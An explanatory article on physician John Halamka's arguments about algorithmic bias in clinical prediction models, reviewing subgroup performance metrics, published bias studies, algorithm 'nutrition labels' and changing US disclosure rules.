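# John Halamka on algorithmic bias and equity in clinical AI

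## John Halamka and his argument about bias

John Halamka is an emergency physician and the president of Mayo Clinic Platform, the health technology arm of the Mayo Clinic hospital group in the United States. Since 2021 he has argued in papers, articles and talks that a medical model built on a narrow group of patients may fail others, and that hospitals rarely find out when it does. A model here is software that uses patient data to make a prediction, such as the chance that someone has a weak heart. Halamka usually calls it an algorithm. The model's training data are the patient records it learned from. Hospitals use such predictions to help choose who gets a scan, a specialist or extra nursing, so errors that mainly affect one group of patients can lead to that group receiving different care.

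Halamka was chief information officer of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a Boston hospital, from 1998 to 2019, according to Mayo Clinic, and for ten of those years he also held that post at Harvard Medical School. He chaired federal panels on health data standards under Presidents George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Mayo Clinic hired him to run Mayo Clinic Platform from 1 January 2020. The Platform lets outside companies develop and test software on de-identified patient records in a secure environment, as Souers explains in *Dr. John D. Halamka Keynote Address*. It also releases its own products, most recently a chatbot for clinicians that Vaidya and Hughes (2026) describe in *Mayo Clinic Platform launches AI tool to streamline clinical decision-making*. Halamka co-founded the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) and chairs its board, which CHAI (2024) announced in March of that year. The coalition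 brings hospitals, technology companies, public agencies and patient groups together to agree on how to test and use AI in medicine.

Halamka's argument reflects this career. He treats bias largely as a problem of missing standards, and in 2021 he expected a public-private consortium to solve it, much as rival experts had once agreed on common formats for health data. He also knows that standards can cause problems. In KFF's *What AI Can Do — And What It Can’t* (2026), a podcast interview with the health policy specialist Chip Kahn, he recalled asking federal agencies in 2009 what they wanted from electronic records. Each request was reasonable, but together they left clinicians with 140 items to enter in an 11-minute visit. Halamka's employer, Mayo Clinic, has a stake in the kind of service he recommends, because it offers Validate, a product that reports a model's bias, sensitivity and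 specificity. Most of the evidence he cites comes from other research groups, so readers can check it.

### The argument, step by step

Halamka said at the online conference of HIMSS, a health information technology society, on 9 August 2021 that algorithms are "only as good as the underlying training data", as quoted in Healthcare Innovation's *Mayo Clinic's Halamka on the 'Perfect Storm' for Innovation Around AI* (2021). To train a model that reads heart tracings, a computer adjusts the model's calculations until the outputs match the diagnoses in the records, without anyone writing out the rules. The model can end up using any feature of the tracing that improves the match, including some that may be associated with illness in one population but only weakly in another.

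The records often describe one place and one kind of patient. Cerrato, Halamka and Pencina (2022) give some of the reasons in the central paper, *A proposal for developing a platform that evaluates algorithmic equity and accuracy*, published in BMJ Health and Care Informatics. Poorer patients typically get fewer diagnostic tests and fewer medicines for chronic conditions, so a disease can look rarer among them than it is. Age and treatment can narrow the data as much as race or income. The equations behind the US cholesterol guidelines come from people aged 40 to 79 who had no heart disease and took no cholesterol-lowering drugs, and Halamka and his co-authors warn that a model built on such data would mislabel many patients who take statins. Even perfectly representative records can contain errors in how people and instruments took the measurements. Halamka and his co-authors borrow the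 example of a "foot ruler" an eighth of an inch too short, which makes everything look longer than it is.

In the 2021 talk, Halamka complained that developers do not publish statistics on how they built each algorithm or where it is fit for use. The 2022 paper calls the market a "Wild West". Its best evidence is a study by Wu and colleagues of 130 AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The public record omitted the number of patients tested for 59 of the devices and discussed results for any demographic subgroup for only 17. These figures describe how the devices were tested, not the data used to train them, but a buyer who lacks both kinds of information has no basis for judging a device.

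Halamka said in the same talk that publishing such information is meant to let a physician judge whether the model will work for the patient in the room, according to Chief Healthcare Executive's *AI Success in Healthcare Requires Transparency, Public-Private Partnership*. Without it, the doctor can't tell whether data from similar patients helped produce the model's result.

Halamka's favourite illustration is a thought experiment. In 2021 he asked his audience to imagine a hospital in Spain using a superb heart-tracing model built on a million "Scandinavian Lutherans". In the 2026 interview the model came from Mayo's 10 million patients in Minnesota and the hospital was in rural Georgia. He presents the case as invented, beginning the 2021 version with an "if" and telling Kahn in 2026, "I'm making this up". Religion is a joking stand-in for ancestry, diet, surroundings and habits that a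 population may share.

Neither version of the story says how well the model works in the end. Halamka leaves open whether it would fail in Georgia, asking, "Will it be good? Will it be bad? Do you know?" The story involves two claims. The first is that models do worse on patients unlike those in their training data. Experiments can test this, and it will be true of some models and false of others. The second is that a hospital cannot tell in advance which kind it has bought. This claim is more modest, and it is enough to justify most of what Halamka wants done.

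Halamka wants developers to report who was in a model's training data and how the model performs for each group of patients, in a short standard label like the one on a food packet. He also wants them to draw their data from many places and many kinds of patients, and he wants each model tested on the patients it will serve before a hospital relies on it.

### How to measure a model

All of this depends on measuring how well a model works. Four measures recur in the literature, and an invented example illustrates them. Of 100 patients, 20 have a weak heart and 80 do not. A model gives 20 of the patients a risk of 60% and the other 80 a risk of 10%, and the hospital flags the high-risk patients for a heart scan.

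| Predicted risk | Patients | Sick | Healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (flagged) | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| 10% (not flagged) | 80 | 8 | 72 |

Sensitivity is the share of sick patients the model flags, here 12 of 20, or 60%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it leaves unflagged, here 72 of 80, or 90%. Both change with the cut-off. If it were set so that the hospital scanned all 100 patients, sensitivity would be 100% and specificity would be zero.

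AUC (area under the curve) doesn't use a cut-off. It is the chance that the model gives a random sick patient a higher predicted risk than a random healthy one, with a tie counting as half. The example has 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient. The sick patient has the higher predicted risk in 12 × 72 = 864 pairs, and the two tie in 672. Counting half the ties adds 336, so the AUC is (864 + 336) / 1,600 = 0.75. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

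Calibration measures how well predicted risks match what happens. In this example they match, since 12 of the 20 patients with a predicted risk of 60% are sick, as are 8 of the 80 with a predicted risk of 10%. If every prediction were halved, to 30% and 5%, the order of the patients would stay the same, so the AUC would still be 0.75. Sensitivity and specificity would also stay the same if the hospital scanned the same 20 people. But every patient would be told half their true risk, and a doctor who treats anyone above 50% would treat nobody.

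An overall figure can also hide poor performance in one group. Suppose that 75 of the 100 patients resemble the people in the training data and 25 do not, and that 15 of the 75 and 5 of the 25 are sick. If the model flags 11 of the 15 sick patients in the first group and 1 of the 5 in the second, its sensitivity is 73% for the first group and 20% for the second. A hospital told only the overall sensitivity of 60% would not know about the gap. Subgroup performance, meaning results computed separately for each group, would reveal it, although the 20% would be a very rough estimate because it is based on five sick patients.

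Halamka mostly uses AUC to describe how well models perform. In the 2021 talk he described a Mayo model that detects a weak heart from an ordinary electrocardiogram. By his account, it had an AUC of 0.93 on past records and 0.92 in a later randomised trial that broke the results down by race, ethnicity, age and gender. So, despite his example of the Lutherans, an electrocardiogram model can perform well in practice. But he did not say how far the trial's patients differed from those in the training data, which the hospital in Spain would need to know.

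Halamka gives calibration less attention than it deserves. *Addressing racial disparities in surgical care with machine learning* (Halamka, Bydon and colleagues, 2022) lists sensitivity, specificity, AUC and bias among the things that Mayo's Validate tool measures, but does not mention calibration. Yet *The Algorithmically Underserved Need Our Attention*, by Halamka, Shah and colleagues, cites a calibration failure in which a model overestimated the risk of heart disease in people with a high body mass index. Such a model can still rank those people correctly by risk.

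### From 2021 to 2026

The core of Halamka's argument has stayed the same for more than five years, but its emphasis has shifted. *Addressing racism with compassion, data analytics*, which he and Cerrato published on 19 January 2021, covered racism in medicine as a whole. In a small part of the article about software, they wrote that several digital tools do not include adequate numbers of people of colour and other minorities. In his HIMSS talk that August, Halamka turned this criticism into a demand for transparency. He also called for developers to validate algorithms across organisations and geographies, according to Healthcare IT News' *John Halamka on the 4 big challenges to AI adoption in healthcare*. The two journal papers followed in 2022, the one with Cerrato and Pencina in April and the one on surgery on 30 September.

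Shortly before a conference talk on 16 November 2022, Halamka raised a different concern in an article written with Nigam Shah of Stanford and Suchi Saria of Johns Hopkins. It describes three groups of "algorithmically underserved" patients, who miss out on medical AI. Some have no electronic records. Others, including certain Native American populations, have too few records to build a good model. A third group goes without a model that works well for them because it works less well for others. Halamka and his co-authors consider withholding the model a harm in itself, and they prefer to release it with warnings about the groups for whom it errs.

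This second worry had grown by the time of the later interviews. At a conference in February 2025, he defended using a heart model that works well only for patients below a certain body weight, as long as doctors used it only for those patients. He also asked whether people in a place without doctors would rather have an imperfect algorithm or nothing. Southwick (2025) reports both remarks in *Mayo Clinic's John Halamka*. On 5 May 2026, he told Kahn that if his own AUC as a doctor were 0.6 and the algorithm's were 0.8, Kahn would probably want the algorithm.

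That comparison is fair in that human doctors also make mistakes and learn from a limited set of patients. But by Halamka's own argument, an AUC depends on both the model and the patients it is tested on, so a model with an AUC of 0.8 in Minnesota could have 0.8 or 0.6 in Georgia. The patient who prefers the algorithm is assuming that somebody measured the 0.8 on people like him.

### What software cannot remove

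Halamka's surgery paper calls it "unrealistic" to expect AI alone to resolve discrimination, because the cultural, ethical and sociological causes are too complex for digital tools. It reports that Black patients who undergo heart surgery in the United States have 17% higher odds of dying and 26% higher odds of a major complication than White patients, even after researchers adjust for other illnesses and for the hospital. Black Americans spend about 20% of their time without health insurance, compared with 12% for White Americans, and they tend to see a surgeon later in the course of a disease.

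How much a surgical model could help depends partly on where the gap arises, and the paper cites studies with conflicting findings on this. Rangrass and colleagues found that hospital quality might explain up to 35% of the difference in deaths after coronary bypass surgery. Silber and colleagues, who used the same national database to study general surgery, found that the difference disappeared once they compared Black and White patients who had been equally ill before the operation. If Silber's group is right, much of the harm occurs before the patient meets a surgeon, and a model that guides the surgeon can't prevent it.

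Cerrato and colleagues add that even a model that is accurate for every subgroup may not benefit them all, because the benefit depends on what the hospital does with the prediction. If a model spots patients in need of follow-up equally well in two neighbourhoods, but the only follow-up clinic is in one of them, opening a clinic in the other would help its residents more than any retraining of the model. Cerrato and colleagues even suggest that hospitals can often reach equity by changing how they allocate care, without looking very deeply into the model's fairness. They cite no example, and the suggestion seems slightly at odds with their main proposal, a system for testing algorithms.

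## How models fail patients unlike those they were built on

Halamka supports his argument with published examples of models that served some patients worse than others. In the 2022 paper, Cerrato and colleagues group most of these examples by the group affected: Black patients, women, or poorer people. Sorting them by what went wrong is more useful for choosing a remedy. One model predicted the wrong quantity. Others learned from too few patients of one sex, from records full of gaps, or from patterns specific to one hospital. More diverse training data would help with only some of these problems.

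### Cost in place of illness

The best-known example is a commercial model that helps US hospitals choose patients for extra care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues found that it favoured White patients over equally sick Black patients. The extra care, which includes dedicated nurses and additional appointments for people with complex illnesses, is expensive, so hospitals try to reserve it for those who need it most. By industry estimates, hospitals and insurers apply tools of this type to about 200 million Americans a year.

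The researchers had unusual access to the model's inputs and outputs, and to what later happened to 43,539 White and 6,079 Black primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. (Cerrato and colleagues mistakenly give the number of Black patients as 6,059.) The model uses a year of insurance claims, without race, to predict how much a patient's care will cost the following year. Cost is a proxy, a quantity the model predicts in place of the one that matters, here illness. It is tempting to use because insurers already record it and sicker people generally cost more.

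But the link between illness and cost differed by race. Black patients in the sample had an average of 1.9 active chronic illnesses, against 1.2 for White patients. Their care cost somewhat more overall, but $1,801 a year less than that of White patients with the same number of illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other possible barriers to care, including transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system and prejudice among doctors.

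The model predicted these lower costs correctly. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, later costs were nearly the same, averaging $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to reach the same predicted cost, and so the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and blood pressure readings also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia.

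Testing each group separately can miss this kind of bias. A hospital that checked the model's calibration by race would have found almost nothing wrong if it compared predicted costs with actual costs. It would have had to compare the scores with patients' illness to see the problem.

The tool was a model whose score influenced access to only one extra service, a care programme, though Cerrato and colleagues loosely describe it as a dataset for determining which patients "require priority attention". The hospital's system automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who considered whether they would benefit. Doctors could in principle correct the score, but they barely did. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at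 random from among those with similar scores.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a fix in two ways. The larger estimate, often the only one readers see, came from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on knowing how ill each patient turned out to be, which a working model would have to predict.

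The researchers also trained new models on the hospital's records, changing only the target. When the models predicted total cost, 14.1% of the highest-risk group was Black. When they predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year, the share was 26.7%. It nearly doubled without any new patients or any change in the racial mix of the training data. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at finding expensive patients, which is a drawback for a hospital that runs the programme partly to save money. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the cost model.

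### Too few X-rays of one sex

Chest X-rays allow a cleaner test of Halamka's central claim, because researchers can change who is in the training data and keep nearly everything else the same. In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues did this with a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients. They trained models to recognise 14 diseases and varied the share of women's images in the training data from 0% to 100%, in steps of 25 percentage points. Every training set was the same size, and the images of men and women included equal numbers of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data and measured the AUC separately for men and women.

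When only a quarter of the training images came from one sex, the models performed significantly worse on average for that sex than models trained on equal numbers of male and female images. The general pattern held with two other network designs and in a second collection of 224,316 X-rays. Larrazabal and colleagues attribute the drop to structural differences between male and female images.

A model trained on equal numbers of men and women did about as well for each sex as one trained only on that sex, even though its training data included half as many X-rays of that sex. So the images of the other sex were still useful, and a developer could replace some of the majority's images with the minority's to help the minority without noticeably harming the majority.

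Cerrato and colleagues overstate this experiment when they cite it as documenting gender bias in medical imaging datasets. Larrazabal's group created the 25/75 split on purpose, using two collections that were 56.5% and 60% male. The experiment is good evidence that a lopsided dataset harms the smaller group, but it doesn't show how many of the models in hospitals were trained on one.

### Records with gaps

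Training data can also include a reasonable number of patients from a group but describe them poorly. Juhn, Ryu and colleagues (2021), a team that included Halamka, looked for this problem in two models that predict whether a child with asthma will have a flare-up within a year. They wanted to compare richer and poorer children, but health records seldom include a family's income or wealth.

They used the HOUSES index, which estimates a household's socioeconomic status from its home. Researchers look up the patient's address in public property records to find the home's value, floor area, and number of bedrooms and bathrooms. They convert each figure into a standard score, which measures how far it is above or below average, and add the four scores together. A higher total means higher status. *Beyond biological risk*, a study of kidney transplants in children, describes standardising the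 property data within each county, which limits the effect of regional differences in house prices. It reports 41 publications linking the index to 62 outcomes.

Juhn's team measured the models' mistakes with the balanced error rate, which is the average of the share of children with a flare-up whom the model misses and the share of children without one whom it wrongly flags. A model with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90% misses 40% of the first group and wrongly flags 10% of the second, so its balanced error rate is 25%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

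The balanced error rate for the poorest quarter of children was 1.35 times the rate for the rest. By a common rule of thumb, a ratio above 1.25 is meaningful. Asthma severity was missing from the records of 41% of the poorer children, compared with 24% of the others. Among children who met the criteria for asthma, 12% of the poorer group had no diagnosis on record, compared with 9.8% of the rest. Juhn told Mayo Clinic's news service that the team had traced the bias to these two problems, missing and inaccurate data.

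That explanation is plausible, since a model cannot use a severity rating that nobody entered. But the study is small. Only 15 of the 113 children in the test group were in the poorest quarter, so a different prediction for one of them would have changed their balanced error rate by six or seven percentage points. The poorest children also had flare-ups far more often in the test group (8 of 15) than in the training group (6 of 22), which could also have made the predictions look worse. Razzano's (2026) review of 17 studies, *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Identifying Social Determinants of Health*, repeats the 41% figure as the share of poorer children with missing records, but the figure refers only to missing severity ratings.

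Liu, Garg and colleagues (2026) used the same index in a later, larger Mayo Clinic study, *Assessing the Impact of Sociodemographic Factors on Artificial Intelligence Models*. They trained four types of model to predict from five years of diagnoses whether a person would develop dementia in the following year. They had HOUSES scores for one of their two groups, 3,041 older residents of Olmsted County, Minnesota. Depending on the model, the balanced error rate was 4% to 18% higher for the poorest quarter of this group than for everyone else. This gap is in the same direction as the asthma result but much smaller.

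| Balanced error rate | Better-off men | Poorest men | Better-off women | Poorest women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 26.9% | 37.7% | 32.7% | 27.5% |
| Logistic regression | 34.0% | 45.9% | 37.8% | 35.7% |
| Support vector machine | 42.7% | 50.0% | 49.1% | 45.6% |
| Naïve Bayes | 39.1% | 57.1% | 39.6% | 39.2% |

The disadvantage was confined to men. For the poorest men, two of the four models did no better than guessing, while the poorest women had error rates equal to or lower than those of better-off women. These estimates are rough, and the random forest's error rate for the poorest men, for example, has a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 49%. Among the 19,572 people in the other group, whose records had no HOUSES scores, living in a deprived neighbourhood was associated with error rates about 5% to 9% higher in three of the four models.

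Missing diagnoses complicate the comparison too. Liu and colleagues point out that poorer people with dementia may never receive a formal diagnosis, and the researchers would count them as healthy. If a model correctly warned of dementia in such a person, the warning would count as an error. Some of the apparent bias may therefore come from the diagnoses used to test the model, and a developer could not remove it by improving the model.

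### Patterns that belong to one hospital

Halamka's example of an imaginary hospital in Spain using a model built on "Scandinavian Lutherans" illustrates the danger of moving a model from one place to another. His published evidence for this danger is a study of *Clostridium difficile*, a bacterium that causes severe and sometimes fatal diarrhoea, often in hospital patients who have taken antibiotics. The researchers used the records of almost 257,000 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital and Michigan Medicine to estimate each patient's risk day by day, according to the University of Michigan's *Machine learning model provides rapid prediction of C. difficile infection risk*. Cerrato and colleagues report that the ten leading risk factors and the ten leading protective factors were "quite different" at the two hospitals.

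They cite this as a reason for external validation, testing a model on patients from a place that supplied none of its training data. But the researchers deliberately trained a separate model for each hospital. The two lists of factors come from two models, each working where it was built, so they don't show one model failing elsewhere. The lists could differ even if a model would work well elsewhere. If doctors usually prescribe two drugs together, one model may rely on the first drug and the other on the second, and both may still estimate much the same risk for a patient.

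The study gives some support to a milder version of Halamka's point. The researchers expected hospitals to differ enough to justify a model for each, and the leading factors did differ. Either hospital would therefore have good reason to test the other's model before using it. Measuring how much accuracy a model loses in the move would require running each one on the other hospital's patients.

Halamka also says that a model from MedStar, a hospital group in the Washington area, failed only six blocks away. Six blocks in an American city can separate very different groups of patients. But this is an anecdote, and without a published study, nobody can check how far the model's accuracy fell, or whether the cause was the patients, the equipment or the way staff filled in the records.

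Such failures could be common without showing up in the literature, because researchers often don't look for them. Razzano reviewed 17 studies that used AI to identify social problems, such as financial hardship, among low-income patients in the United States. Few of the studies externally validated their models.

### What more diverse data would fix

Of these examples, the X-ray experiment most clearly supports Halamka's call for more diverse data, because adding images of the missing sex improved the results for that sex.

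The cost model is the clearest exception. Even if its developer had trained it on equal numbers of Black and White patients, Black patients would still have cost less for the same illness, and the model would have learned to predict those lower costs. Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, argue from this case that representative data are not enough, because the choice of what to predict can create bias by itself.

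They built a tool called AEquity to catch such problems early. It trains a small network to compress and rebuild patient records, and tracks how quickly the errors shrink as the number of records grows. It uses this rate to estimate how many records a model would need to learn each group's patterns. If that number differs greatly between Black and White patients with the same label, such as "high risk", the label may mean something different for each group.

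Gulamali and colleagues tried the tool on 1,024 records from the cost example, chosen to represent Black and White patients equally. The estimates for high-risk Black and White patients differed by a factor of about 1.4 when the target was total cost, but did not differ significantly when the target was active chronic conditions. So the warning sign appeared even though the data were balanced by race.

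They also used AEquity to decide which chest X-rays to collect, and here more data did help. The tool recommended keeping the groups in their natural proportions for four of nine findings and concentrating on one group for the other five. Gulamali and colleagues report that this reduced the gap in AUC between Black and White patients by 29% to 96.5%.

A smaller gap is not always an improvement. The 29% figure is for consolidation, a sign that fluid or other material has filled part of the lung, and that gap narrowed slightly because results got worse for both groups. The AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.63 for White patients and from 0.65 to 0.61 for Black patients. The method did better on atelectasis, or collapsed lung tissue, where the AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.69 for Black patients and from 0.69 to 0.70 for White patients.

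If clinics do not record how severe poor children's asthma is, better record-keeping would help more than adding poor children from the same clinics, whose records would also lack the severity. Liu's team tried a cheaper option for dementia, using software to generate artificial records that resembled those of real poorer patients until rich and poor were equally represented in the training data. This narrowed the gap on whichever measure of poverty they had used to balance the data, but sometimes widened it on another. In the larger group, balancing by a state ranking of neighbourhoods increased the gap on a national ranking from 5.6% to 9.3% in one model.

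The measures give different results because they identify different people as poor. Only 12% of people in the poorest quarter by HOUSES also lived in an area that the national ranking classed as deprived. A developer who promises data that represent "the poor" therefore has to say how they define that group.

Finally, some models work slightly better for a disadvantaged minority than for the majority. Campbell, Bose and Masino (2024), in *Conceptualizing bias in EHR data*, trained four types of model to recognise which of 9,554 children in the Philadelphia area had become obese, from their earlier diagnoses and basic facts such as age and race. A quarter of the children were Black and 60% were White. The AUC was 0.78 to 0.79 for Black children and 0.74 to 0.76 for White children. It was also higher for children on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes (0.79 to 0.80),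 than for the other children (0.74 to 0.76).

Campbell and colleagues suggest that the most informative diagnoses were more common among the disadvantaged children. An earlier diagnosis of asthma was among the best predictors of obesity in all four models, and almost half the children with that diagnosis were Black. If they are right, a group's size in the training data matters less than how often its members show the signs the model relies on.

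The result has limits. The researchers started with 49,694 pairs of obese and non-obese children and kept fewer than a tenth, mostly because the others lacked suitable weight measurements at both of the visits studied. That may have removed many of the children with patchy records, for whom the asthma study suggests predictions would be worst. The advantage also did not extend to every small group. AUCs for children of more than one race were 0.73 to 0.76, and these children were so few, at 1.3% of the sample, that the estimates varied widely from one test to the next.

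## Reporting results by patient group and limiting use accordingly

A hospital will notice that a model works worse for some patients, whatever the cause, only if somebody counts the results for those patients separately. Halamka wants developers to publish these counts. He also wants hospitals to keep using a model for the patients it serves well, while limiting its use to protect the others.

### What an average hides

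Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease, 900 from group A and 100 from group B. A model flags 810 of the patients in group A and 60 of those in group B. Its sensitivity is 90% for group A and 60% for group B, but 87% overall. Even if the model missed every sick patient in group B, its overall sensitivity would still be 81%.

A confidence interval shows how rough the figure for a small group is. At the usual level of 95%, it is a range of true values reasonably compatible with what the researchers counted. For a proportion, a common choice is Wilson's formula:

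(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of patients and z is 1.96. The interval is about 50% to 69% for 60 patients out of 100, and about 31% to 83% for 6 out of 10. Even with only ten sick patients from group B, the hospital would have good reason to think that the model does worse for that group, since the interval for group A is 88% to 92%. But it could not tell whether the model misses one in six of group B's sick patients or two-thirds of them. To estimate the share to within five percentage points, it would need about 370 sick patients from group B.

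Results become less reliable as patients are divided into smaller groups. Five ethnic groups, two sexes and four age bands make 40 combinations, so 1,000 sick patients would leave an average of 25 in each. A model would appear to perform poorly in some of the 40 by chance alone. *AI-Ready Multimodal Wearable Biosensors Beyond Glucose*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends choosing the groups before the analysis and publishing a confidence interval with each result.

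The review also warns about patients for whom a device gives no valid result. Suppose a sensor gives no reading for 40 of the 100 sick patients in group B and correctly flags 54 of the other 60. Its sensitivity among patients with a reading is 90%, but it has found only 54 of the 100 sick patients.

### From a food label to a risk rank

In his 2021 HIMSS talk, Halamka asked, "Shouldn't we, as a society, demand a nutrition label on our algorithms?" (Jercich, *Addressing AI bias with an algorithmic 'nutrition label'*). The following year, Cerrato and colleagues wrote a sample label for a fictional product called RadiologyIntel.

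| Field | Entry on the label |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Helping radiologists make diagnoses from abdominal CT scans |
| Input data | Images, radiologists' reports, notes on symptoms, laboratory results |
| Training data | 55,000 inpatients at an academic medical centre in Virginia, 2014 to 2016 |
| Validation data | 35,000 inpatients at a community hospital |
| Ethnic make-up | 60% non-Hispanic White, 18% Hispanic, 13% Black, 6% Asian, 3% other |
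| Sex | 55% male, 45% female |
| Outcome and time horizon | Placeholders |
| Method | Convolutional neural network, with the software and hardware used |
| Evidence | One retrospective analysis and one prospective trial |
| Performance | AUC 0.85, accuracy 75%, summary receiver operating curve 0.75; sensitivity and specificity blank |
| Bias assessment | The names of two software tools |
| FDA status | Approved December 2020 |
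| Warnings | Not for independent diagnosis; stop using it if performance or the patients change significantly |

The label gives the make-up of the population but only overall accuracy. If the test patients had the same ethnic mix, an accuracy of 75% could mean 75% for everyone, or 80% for most patients and about 42% for Black patients. The entry on bias doesn't show which is true, because it names the tools without giving their findings. Cerrato and colleagues call their design a simplified starting point. They also suggest a service that would compare competing products, much as the magazine Consumer Reports compares cars and appliances.

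Mayo's product, Platform_Validate, supplies the missing part by running a developer's model on a large set of patient records. In an example from Halamka and colleagues' surgery paper, the model predicts whether someone with signs of appendicitis will need an operation or can take antibiotics. Its inputs might include the patient's demographics, earlier diagnoses, past abdominal problems and family history. Validate then produces a table of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. This table is enough to calculate sensitivity, specificity and the predictive values, which are the shares of flagged patients who are sick and of unflagged patients who are healthy. The paper also lists AUC, but calculating it requires results at many cut-offs, and one such table covers only one.

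Validate can also assess bias by race, ethnicity, age, gender, obesity, behavioural health, genetic history and socioeconomic status. In *Changing the Future of Health Care with the Right AI Validating Tools*, Halamka and Cerrato say these results will help clinicians decide whether a model suits their practice. They also promise developers faster adoption and an easier path to regulatory approval.

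By May 2026 Halamka was describing a fuller system at Mayo. He told KFF that every algorithm there has a data card, which describes the patients in the training data, including their traits, genes and environmental exposures. A model card shows how the algorithm performs in practice, broken down by race, ethnicity, zip code, age and gender. Mayo also gives the algorithm one of six ranks based on the harm it could do if it were wrong. For example, an algorithm that wrongly advised a patient to eat more vegetables would probably hurt nobody, but one that injected insulin automatically could put a patient in a coma. Approval takes a week or two.

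The model card and the risk rank are most useful together. Missing 40% of one group might be tolerable in a tool that suggests a daily walk, but not in one that decides who gets an urgent scan.

### How little developers used to disclose

The counts Halamka relies on to show that buyers lack this information are several years old. They come from a 2021 study by Wu and colleagues, in which only 17 of 130 FDA-approved devices came with any discussion of a demographic subgroup. Cerrato and colleagues report that 93 of the devices had no reported evaluation at more than one site, and that 126 relied solely on retrospective studies, which look back at existing records. In May 2026 Kahn put the number of authorised AI devices at roughly 950. Most of those now on the market therefore came after the study, and its percentages may not apply to them.

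In 2022, Lu and colleagues compared the documentation for 12 models from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, with 15 sets of reporting guidelines. They found a median completion rate of 39%. According to Halamka and colleagues, at least half of the documentation lacked information on usefulness, reliability, transparency and fairness. Lu's study came before a federal rule that made suppliers of health record software disclose much more.

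### Federal rules at the end of 2026

The rule required something close to Halamka's label. From January 2025, health record software with a predictive tool had to give users access to 31 facts about the tool to earn federal certification. Hospitals need certified software for certain Medicare programmes. The facts include who built and paid for the tool, its intended patients, its known risks, its training data and its test performance, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also mentions out-of-scope uses, a field where a developer could warn that a model does badly for certain patients. The rule cited Model Facts, a label that Duke University's health innovation institute first made for a sepsis model, according to the institute's *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance*.

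The government has now withdrawn these requirements. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) published a new rule, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. The rule removes the 31 disclosures, which included validation results by demographic group, according to Pennic's (2026) *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*. It also ends developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools.

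ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of the public comments opposed the removal, and that some commenters pointed out that the real readers are a hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. Halamka's experience partly supports both sides. He told KFF that he doubted individual patients would look at a data card or model card, and that they would need a simpler sign of whether to believe a result. But at Mayo the cards inform the decision to put an algorithm into use, well before a doctor sees its output.

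ONC also said the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination. But the FDA does not review many of the decision tools built into health records. The discrimination rule, issued in 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals and other organisations that provide or pay for care, and does not require developers to publish anything. These organisations must make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

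That duty took effect on 1 May 2025 and is still in force. A federal court struck down the 2024 rule's provisions on gender identity, but HHS (2026), the US health department, announced in June that the core protections remained. The Federal Register's list of invalidated sections does not include the section on decision tools. It is uncertain how strictly the department will enforce the duty. The American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* points to changed priorities, a reorganisation and the removal of online guidance.

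From 28 December, a hospital will still have to look for discrimination, but the developer will no longer have to supply the evidence unless their contract requires it. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias* (Runquist, 2026) includes sample contract clauses and a tiered approach for small hospitals and those serving many poor patients. A large hospital group can probably insist on the clauses, but a small rural hospital may have to accept whatever the developer chooses to publish.

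### A model that works only for some

A hospital that separates results by patient group may find that a model works well for most patients and badly for the rest. Halamka's answer is to limit its use. In February 2025 he defended a model that predicts heart disease and death. According to Southwick, he said that it works very well for people with a body mass index below 31 but "not so good if it's above 35", and he set the limit for using it at 31. For someone 1.75 metres tall, an index of 31 is about 95 kilograms and 35 is about 107.

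Halamka gave no accuracy figures for either group. His limit also excludes people with a body mass index between 31 and 35, for whom he did not say how well the model works. The limit excludes many adults in the United States, where about two in five have an index of 30 or more.

In a 2022 article on the "algorithmically underserved", Halamka and colleagues argued that withholding a good model because it works less well for some patients would be like denying the Pooled Cohort Equations to 260 million people because the equations work badly for 40 million.

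Those equations, which underlie the cholesterol guidelines, estimate a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke and were built on data from people aged 40 to 79. The two figures cannot be right, because they add up to 300 million, close to the entire US population, including children. Only about 150 million Americans are aged 40 to 79, and some already have heart disease or take statins.

The argument would still hold with smaller numbers, but the proportion matters. The article's figures imply that the equations fail for about one person in seven. The share could be considerably larger if, according to the article, they also overestimate risk for heavier people generally.

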